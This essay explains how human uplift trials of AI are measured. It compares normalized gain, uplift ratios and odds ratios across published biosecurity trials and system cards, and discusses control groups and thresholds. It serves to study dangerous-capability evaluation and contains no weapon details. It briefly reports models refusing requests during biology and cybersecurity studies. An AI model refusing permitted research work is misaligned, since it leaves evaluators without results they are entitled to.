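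Vickers (2001), in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, also tested percentage change, which divides each patient's improvement by the patient's starting score. The imaginary trial had 100 patients with an average pain score of 50 out of 100 and a treatment that lowered it by 5. The best possible pain score is 0, so a patient's starting score is also the room left to improve. Percentage change in pain is therefore exactly the patient's normalized gain, although Vickers doesn't use that name. The chance of detecting the treatment's effect was:

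| Method | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test scores alone | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Raw gains | 50.7% | 70.5% | 97.7% |
| Individual normalized gains (percentage change in pain) | 45.1% | 67.0% | 97.1% |
| Analysis of covariance | 72.3% | 82.3% | 98.6% |

Analysis of covariance was always the best method, and normalized gain was always slightly worse than raw gain. When Vickers doubled both the spread of scores and the treatment effect, the other methods did as well as before, but the chance of detecting the effect with normalized gain fell from 67% to 33% at a correlation of 0.5. This happened because some patients now started close to 0, which left them little room to improve, and dividing by such a small number magnifies small errors.

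The simulated treatment lowered pain by a fixed number of points, which may have favored raw gains. Vickers therefore also tried a treatment that lowered each patient's pain by an average of 10%, which should suit percentage change. Raw gains still gave the stronger evidence about 65% of the time.

These results are a good reason not to test an AI's effect by comparing individual normalized gains, especially if some participants are experts. They matter less for a trial of novices who all start near zero, because everyone has almost the same room to improve and dividing by it changes little.

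Researchers can still report the effect as a share. Vickers recommends analysis of covariance for the statistical test, then using the average starting score to convert the result to a percentage. For uplift, it makes more sense to divide the adjusted difference between the arms by the gap remaining in the control arm. For a patient who started at 50 in the acupuncture trial, this gives 12.7 / 40.5, or about 0.31.

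The simple equation assumes that the treatment adds the same number of points at every starting score, but under g the number depends on the starting score. Suppose everyone in the control arm closes 20% of their gap and everyone in the AI arm closes 50%, which matches the averages of 44% and 65% above. The AI then adds 27 points for someone who starts at 10% but only 9 for someone who starts at 70%. The two regression lines therefore converge, meeting at a perfect score.

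Researchers can allow for this by fitting a separate slope for each arm. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that testing whether an effect differs between people takes about four times as many participants as testing whether there is an effect. Most uplift trials are too small for that, so their single adjusted difference is best read as an average for the kinds of people who took part.

### When people choose whether to use AI

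Random assignment makes these methods agree, apart from differences due to chance. Without it, they can give very different answers, as the statistician Frederic Lord showed in 1967 with an example now known as Lord's paradox.

Lord imagined a university that recorded its students' weights in September and the following June. One statistician found that neither the men's average weight nor the women's had changed, and concluded that there was nothing to explain. Another used analysis of covariance and found that men gained significantly more than women who had started at the same weight.

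Both calculations were correct. If a man and a woman both weigh 70 kg, he is below the men's average and will probably be a little heavier next time, while she is above the women's average and will probably be a little lighter. Comparing men and women with equal starting weights can therefore show a difference even though neither group's average has changed.

The same thing can happen when people decide for themselves whether to use an AI. Suppose those who choose the AI rise from 60% to 68%, and those who don't rise from 40% to 48%. Within each group, an extra point on the pre-test goes with 0.7 extra points on the post-test. The three methods now disagree:

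- Raw gains are 8 points in both groups, so the AI seems to have no effect.
- Normalized gain is 0.20 with the AI and 0.13 without it, so the AI seems to help slightly.
- Analysis of covariance gives 20 − 0.7 × 20 = 6 points, so the AI seems to help more.

Each method requires a different assumption about how the AI users would have scored without the AI. If we compare raw gains, we assume they would also have gained 8 points and reached 68%. Using g, we assume they would have closed the same share of their gap as the non-users and reached about 65%. With analysis of covariance, we assume they would have scored the same as non-users with equal pre-test scores, which gives an average of 62%. We can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right, because these people all used the AI the second time.

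Many statisticians have concluded that comparing changes and analysis of covariance answer different questions. In *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) argue instead that both methods can estimate the same causal effect but tend to err in opposite directions. They simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6.0 kg. Comparing changes in weight gave an estimate of 0.0 kg. Analysis of covariance gave 6.0 kg when the starting weights were exact, but 7.8 kg when they contained measurement error. Averaging two measurements of the starting weight lowered the latter estimate to 7.0 kg.

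Tennant and colleagues built an effect into their simulation that raw changes were bound to miss, so it doesn't prove that analysis of covariance is always better. Comparing raw changes gives the right answer if the groups would have changed equally without the treatment. That assumption might be reasonable for two similar teams that got an AI at different times, but it's much less plausible for volunteers who adopt an AI because they are ambitious or struggling.

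Adjusting for the pre-test can't remove such differences in motivation either, so a study of people who chose their own tools shouldn't report g as the AI's effect.

### What the control group should have

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND-led project that interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized, and the median study had 110 participants. The interviewees described several problems that random assignment doesn't solve.

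Researchers first had to decide what to give the control group. Some studies allowed only basic internet search, while others offered different software or access to human experts. This choice can affect the normalized gain as much as the AI does. Suppose people score 30% with only books, 44% with internet search, 58% with last year's AI, and 65% with a new one. The new AI closes 50% of the gap to a perfect score when compared with books, 37.5% when compared with search, and 17% when compared with the older AI.

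These figures serve different purposes, and none of them is wrong. Search is a sensible comparison for measuring what AI adds in total. An older AI is a better comparison for deciding whether to release a new model when people can already use the old one. Working without AI also gets harder to define as AI becomes part of ordinary software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before they had AI assistants.

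Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total gain, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose people score 20% without AI, then 40%, 60% and 80% with three successive models. Each model adds only 20 points, which may seem acceptable every time, but together they add 60 points and close three quarters of the original gap to 100%. A trial could include both a group with search and a group with the older model, but it would need more participants.

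The AI should also be the only difference between the conditions. If the AI group gets a training session, a better interface or a suggested way of working, g will include their benefit too. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off.

### Control participants who use AI

Control participants in an AI trial can often open a chatbot in another window. Suppose the true average scores are 44% without AI and 65% with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses an AI as good as the one in the trial. The control group's average rises to about 49%, and the measured normalized gain falls from 0.375 to 0.31.

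Dropping the people who cheated makes the two groups no longer comparable, because those people may have been the ones who found the task hardest or cared most about succeeding. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, whatever they did. Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed the rules as a secondary result.

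In this example, the measured difference is 15.75 points. If everyone in the AI group used the AI, the rate of AI use differs between the groups by 75 percentage points, and dividing 15.75 by 0.75 gives the true difference of 21 points. This correction works only if researchers know how many people cheated and if group assignment affected scores only through the use of AI.

Correcting for people in the AI group who ignore the AI may be unnecessary. Uplift is the effect of access to the AI, so their scores belong in the average if real users would be about as likely to ignore it.

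The practitioners suggested several ways to prevent cheating, such as supplying restricted laptops, blocking AI websites and monitoring screens. Researchers can also offer an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Rewards for good performance make participants try as hard as someone with a real goal would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

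The AI's help can also reach the control group without anyone breaking a rule. Someone with the AI might share its advice with a friend in that group. Scheduling the groups at different times makes this less likely. In workplaces and classrooms, researchers can randomize whole teams or classes, although they then need many more people.

### Models that change during a study

A company can update an AI model without telling the people who are studying it. One interviewee saw a model start to refuse more requests during the planning of a cybersecurity study, and could no longer get the earlier version. In a trial lasting months, the first and last participants may effectively use different tools.

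If an update to the AI reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in the trial, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result averages over two versions and may not describe either. If people join at different times, some will use mostly the old version and others mostly the new one. Researchers should therefore keep assigning people to both groups throughout the trial, so that the two groups take part over the same months.

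Researchers can also ask the company to guarantee a fixed version, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. *Beyond Automation* names the exact version of the coding agent and its underlying model, so readers at least know what the result applies to. Even a fixed model can become outdated before a trial ends, as happened in the eight-week laboratory trial.

### Unequal skill with AI

Suppose experienced AI users score 80% with an assistant and beginners score 50%, while both would score 44% without it. If half the AI group is experienced, the group averages 65% and the normalized gain is 0.375. If 80% are experienced, the average is 74% and the normalized gain is 0.54.

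Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but in a small trial most of the experienced AI users could still end up in one group. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring experience with AI beforehand and randomizing separately within each level. All pre-tests should also take place before people learn their group. Someone who knows they will get the AI might not try hard on the pre-test, which would inflate g.

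A short lesson in using the AI would reduce the differences between participants, but whether to give one depends on what the trial is for. One of the practitioners distinguished how well people can use an AI today from how well they might use it a few years after its release. A trial with untrained participants measures the first, but a safety decision often depends on the second, particularly for an open-weight model.

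### Expectations that researchers can't hide

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one. But people using a chatbot know they have it, and people without one usually know they don't. Those with the AI may work harder because they expect to do well, or check less because they trust it. Control participants may give up, or try harder to prove they don't need help.

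If disappointment lowered the control group's average from 44% to 38%, the AI would seem to close 0.44 of the remaining gap instead of 0.375. Extra effort by the control group would make the gain look smaller. Researchers can log the time people spend working, but they can't easily separate a loss of motivation from the effects of a task that is slower or more discouraging without AI.

Paskov and colleagues note that expectations can also be treated as a normal part of using AI. If someone attempts a difficult project only because an AI makes it seem possible, the AI has still helped them in a way. Researchers should try to remove the effect of expectations if they want to measure what the AI's answers contribute, but they may need to keep it if they want to predict what people will do with access to the AI.

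Graders can mark written plans without knowing who had the AI. This works less well if a plan reads like a chatbot wrote it, so researchers should also ask graders to guess which plans involved AI and check how often they are right.

Disappointed control participants may also leave. If those who struggle most drop out, the AI's effect should normally look smaller, because the AI group is then compared with an unusually capable control group. For example, if 20 of 100 control participants leave and they would have averaged 20%, the control group's average rises from 44% to 50%, and the AI's share of the remaining gap falls from 0.375 to 0.30. *Principles and Guidelines* describes a trial with this pattern of dropout, but lists it as something that exaggerates the AI's effect. Researchers should try to test everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped working on the task, and report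 how many are missing from each group.

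## The same trials under different measures

Even with a fair control arm, researchers have to choose how to express the difference between people with and without the AI. They can report normalized gain, which is the share of the control arm's gap to a perfect score that the AI closed. AI developers have often preferred the uplift ratio, and some researchers use an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The choice can change which of two results looks more worrying.

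### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one condition, and most did a single task.

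Everyone could search the internet, but people in the control condition could not use any AI, including the summaries in Google's search results. People in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

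Alternating between conditions removes differences in ability between the two groups, but ten people is a small sample, however many questions they answer. The participants may also have learned things from the AI that helped them on later questions without it, which would make its effect look smaller. The coding tasks had about 15 participants each, divided between the two conditions.

The study's headline result is that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracies are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The ratio of these accuracies is about 3.4, while their odds ratio is about 3.9, or closer to 4.2 if the unrounded accuracies were slightly different. So 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, and the novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI.

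The odds ratio differs little from the ratio of accuracies here because nearly everyone failed without AI. If the control group had scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. The normalized gain for the rise from 5% to 17% is 0.13, well inside Hake's low band.

The AI models sometimes scored much higher alone than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2%, novices with AI scored 25.3%, and experts with only the internet scored 32.5%. The novices could have beaten the experts by submitting the AI's answers, but they used their own judgement and scored lower. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, AI alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the AI's answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. A similar trial with people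 who knew when to trust the AI would probably have found more uplift.

AI didn't help on one of the eight sets, a long task called Long-Form Virology. Novices without it scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on. They suspect that novices therefore had to read a paper, which they could manage without AI, instead of searching for the right method. If so, the result is little evidence of how much AI would help someone who had to find the paper first.

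The researchers also mistakenly left a required part out of the participants' instructions, so they graded the participants' last section on seven criteria instead of the ten they used for AI models working alone. The models hadn't received the paper, and two of them refused most or all of the requests, with refusals scored as zero. These differences make comparisons between people and AI alone unreliable on this task, but they don't affect the comparison between the two groups of people.

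### Four measures of the same results

The study had no pre-test, so the control group's score takes its place in the formula for g. Here are four of the tasks under four measures:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Uplift ratio | Odds ratio | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 0.24 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
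| ABC-Bench (Fragment) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 | 0.73 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest uplift ratio in the table, but the lowest g of the three tasks on which AI helped. A regulator deciding which of those three tasks to worry about most would rank it first by the ratio and last by g.

Both measures depend on the difference between the two scores. To get g, we divide that difference by the share of answers the control group got wrong, which was 95%, 90% and 83% on the three tasks. These shares are so similar that g mostly follows the raw difference. The ratio also depends on the share the control group got right, which varied more than threefold, from 5.1% to 16.7%. If the control group had scored 10.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and the AI had added the same 22.6 points,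 the ratio would have dropped from 5.4 to 3.2, while g would have risen only from 0.24 to 0.25.

If U is the uplift ratio and c is the control group's score as a fraction, then:

g = (U − 1) × c / (1 − c)

odds ratio = U / (1 − g)

The first equation multiplies the proportional improvement by the odds of succeeding without AI. Those odds were only about 0.05 on the Virology Capabilities Test, so even a fivefold improvement closed less than a quarter of the gap. In the second equation, the odds ratio grows with both the ratio and g. Both were high for the ABC-Bench task, which is why its odds ratio is so large.

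The scoring rule also affects both the ratio and g. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people had to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and a novice judges each one correctly 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right rises from 8% to 33%, so the ratio is 4.2 and g is 0.27. If each statement were marked separately, the ratio would be 1.3 and g would be 0.50. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements each person would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer, and people with AI did better on that measure too.

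The length of the trial can also change the results. Participants submitted their best guess every half hour. Scores with AI rose over time on most of the tests, while scores without it hardly changed. A shorter time limit would therefore have lowered both the ratio and g.

Small groups make the ratio particularly unstable when few control participants succeed. The averages for the ABC-Bench task are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with AI and one of six succeeding without it. If so, a second success in the control group would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 2.3, and no successes in that group would have made it infinite. The same changes would have moved g from 0.73 to only 0.67 and 0.78, respectively.

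### The case for the uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues want the uplift ratio to be the main measure of harmful uplift. They argue that anyone can understand it, because 1 means no change and 5 means people do five times as well. The ratio also has no units, which they think makes it comparable between studies that measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of a plan.

A ratio is easy to understand but easy to misread. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 19% to 95% both have a ratio of 5, but people still nearly always fail after the first and nearly always succeed after the second. The normalized gain g is 0.04 for the first rise and 0.94 for the second.

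The argument about units is weaker. A ratio makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of the thing being measured. Time and weight have such a zero, but ratings of quality usually don't. If graders rate plans from 1 to 10 and AI raises the average from 2 to 6, the ratio is 3. If they had numbered the same ten grades from 0 to 9, the average would have risen from 1 to 5, a ratio of 5. Normalized gain is 0.5 on both scales, because shifting the scale changes neither the improvement nor the room there was to improve.

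When nobody in the control group succeeds, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and call this a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has let people do something they couldn't do before. They think such a result deserves the closest scrutiny. This has some appeal, because g could make the same result look trivial. For example, g is 0.01 if an AI lets 1% of people do something catastrophic that nobody could do before.

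But even if all ten people in a control group fail, the true success rate without AI could plausibly be as high as 26%. If the AI has no effect and only one person succeeds in a trial with ten people in each group, there is a 50% chance that person is in the AI group, which would make the ratio infinite. An infinite ratio also can't distinguish an AI that helps one person in ten from an AI that helps everyone. If both groups score zero, as they did on another of the ABC-Bench tasks, the ratio is undefined.

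Researchers don't need an infinite ratio to warn that the AI may have made something newly possible. They could report that none of ten people succeeded without AI and four of ten succeeded with it, and give an interval for each success rate to show how uncertain this is.

### Thresholds that nobody can reach

The ratio has the opposite problem when the control group does well. Nobody can score above 100%, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the control group's score. Novices without AI scored 58.2% on Long-Form Virology, so a perfect score with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.7.

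This matters because thresholds for uplift have used ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect. Anthropic used the same number in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model). It judged that uplift of at least 5 times would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. What these thresholds require depends heavily on how people do without AI:

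| Score without AI | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for 2.8 times | g at that score | Score needed for 5 times | g at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.8% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 20 | 14% | 0.09 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 0.45 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | 0.60 | impossible | – |
| 40% | 2.5 | impossible | – | impossible | – |

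In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet and 2.53 for Opus. The normalized gains are 0.23 and 0.51.

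Since the control group scored 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4, so Opus 4 could not have reached the threshold of 5 even if it had helped everyone write a perfect plan. Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it means a difference of 80 points, it was also impossible to meet, because the control group had only 75 points left to gain. If it means an average score of at least 80% with AI, it was possible and required a ratio of at least 3.2.

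The thresholds seem to have come from an analysis of the whole threat. If someone's chance of carrying out an attack is well below 1%, it can easily rise fivefold. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker test than real life, and said it had adopted a similar threshold for them to be conservative. That would be conservative if AI raises scores on written plans more than it raises the chance of a real attack. But the plans had a much higher starting score, which made the upper threshold impossible to reach.

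The ratio for Opus 4 was below even the lower threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a dangerous level of uplift and released the model with stricter protections. The decision also drew on other tests, but a company that applied its thresholds mechanically would have classed Opus 4 as an acceptable risk.

The small groups made the ratio very uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on either side of the control group's average. If this is the uncertainty in the average, the true value could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. With Opus 4 fixed at 63%, the ratio would then be between 5.3, above the threshold for significant risk, and 1.7, well inside the acceptable range. The same uncertainty puts g between 0.58 and 0.40. (If the 13 points are instead the standard deviation of people's scores, the averages are more certain, and Cohen's d is about 2.9.)

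Every plan in the trial also contained at least one critical failure. A score of 63% on the grading rubric therefore doesn't mean a 63% chance of success, and 2.53 doesn't mean that the AI made success 2.53 times as likely. If researchers had counted only plans without a critical failure, every group would have scored zero, so the ratio would have been undefined and g would have been 0. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's. This is useful evidence that would have been lost in an all-or-nothing count.

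The same article describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the AI to help. The ratio in such a trial would almost certainly have been close to 1, however good the model was.

### What developers measured in 2026

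Few developers have published uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. The list must have left out older work, since OpenAI and Meta both published trials in 2024. The most detailed recent results also come from Anthropic, but the company has moved away from the ratio.

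Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol involving a known virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, 10% of the total. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and 10 people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

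A fixed target like this avoids the cap on the ratio, which would be a bigger problem for trained biologists than for novices. It is also closer to what matters, because a group that met it would probably produce some workable plans. If each of the 18 failures had an independent 10% chance of occurring, about 15% of protocols would contain none. But a fixed target doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't take the control group's result into account. If the biologists could have met the target with a search engine, they would also have met it with the AI, even if the AI had contributed nothing. Anthropic did include a control group of six people, and reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better.

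Counting failures instead of successes also changes the ratio. People with Mythos Preview made 35% fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6, but they avoided only 20% more (13.7 of the 18 failures, compared with 11.4 for people with Opus 4.6). Normalized gain is 0.35, the same as the reduction in failures.

Comparisons with earlier trials are less certain. People with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in a previous trial, fewer than people with Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours to work, but the earlier group could spread them over four days instead of three. The difference in failures might be due to the schedule, the participants or chance, so it's weak evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

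Another trial of Mythos Preview had ten participants and, as Anthropic describes it, no control group. Participants had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. The result would have been notable if graders had found even one plan that was both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, but they found none. Looking for the single best plan makes sense when one success could be disastrous. However, the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed without seeing what similar people would have written alone. The chance that at least one plan qualifies also rises with the number of participants, so a trial of 100 people would be much more likely to produce a notable result than a trial of ten.

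By November 2026, Anthropic was also reporting time saved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's latest system card, in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the work the model sped up would probably have failed.

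A ratio suits time better than test scores, because there is no limit to how long a task can take without help. If a working day is eight hours and people used all 16 hours, then by the graders' estimates they worked 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times as fast with Opus 5.5. The shares of time saved, 87% and 76%, are much closer together, and the gap would shrink further as models got faster. However, these figures rely on the graders' guesses about how long people would have taken without help, which could have been measured with a control group.

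Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross its higher threshold for biology, but asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. That is hard to answer because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the thresholds in words, with the lower one for help in making known weapons and the higher one for help in making novel ones. It does use a number for AI research, where the test is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. That ratio has no ceiling, because progress can double from any starting point.

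Outside testers have also described uplift without measuring it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the organisation's specialists held technical conversations with the OpenAI model and concluded that it gave experts "meaningful" uplift. An experienced biologist's opinion is useful, but we can't compare it with another company's trial under any formula.

### What a report should include

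Reports should give the scores and the number of people in each group at each starting level, because readers can't recover the scores from a ratio of 2.5. They should also give the AI's score without a person's help, where it can do the task by itself.

Each measure also needs an interval. Suppose five of 50 people succeed without AI and 15 of 50 succeed with it. Approximate 95% intervals are:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
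|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points | 5 to 35 points |
| Uplift ratio | 3.0 | 1.2 to 7.6 |
| g | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

If the threshold is a ratio of 5, this trial can't show that the AI is safely below it, even though the best estimate is 3. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be acceptable and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to meet that standard, as the wide interval in the eight-week laboratory trial illustrates.

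They also recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. This number depends on the success rate without AI as well as on the ratio. A trial would need about 28 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but about 470 to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, also a ratio of 5. Trials of rare successes would therefore be extremely expensive, which is one reason to score partial progress as well.

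If two AI systems share a control group, all four measures rank them in the same order. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4 whether we compare the gain in points (38 against 17), the ratio to the control score (2.53 against 1.70), or the normalized gain (0.51 against 0.23). The choice of measure matters when we compare different tests or different people, or when we set a threshold.

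The difference in the chance of success is usually the most relevant measure for deciding whether to release a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. With 100 attempts a year, an AI that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by 5 but adds only 0.4 successes a year, while an AI that raises it from 20% to 30% multiplies it by 1.5 and adds ten. An AI might also encourage more people to try, which a trial with a fixed number of participants can't measure.

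That calculation needs realistic success rates, and test scores rarely provide them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the evidence in biology is still too thin to support a numerical threshold. The ratio can be more useful to someone who already has an estimate of today's risk, perhaps from past attacks, because they could multiply that estimate by the ratio from a trial. This assumes that the ratio would be about the same outside the trial, which is doubtful if the control group scored 25% on a task that almost nobody could complete in reality.

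Normalized gain is suited to a different question, about how much of what stops people from succeeding is removed by the AI. A government that relies on a task's difficulty for protection might ask this to find out how much difficulty is left. The success rate of people with AI is enough to show whether they can do something dangerous, and comparing it with the control group's rate shows how much of that success is due to the AI.

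Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, since the same data can look alarming under one measure and reassuring under another. They should also run a pilot to check that the threshold can be reached. If the control group in the pilot scores 25%, a threshold of five times the control score would require 125%, so the researchers need a harder task or a different measure.
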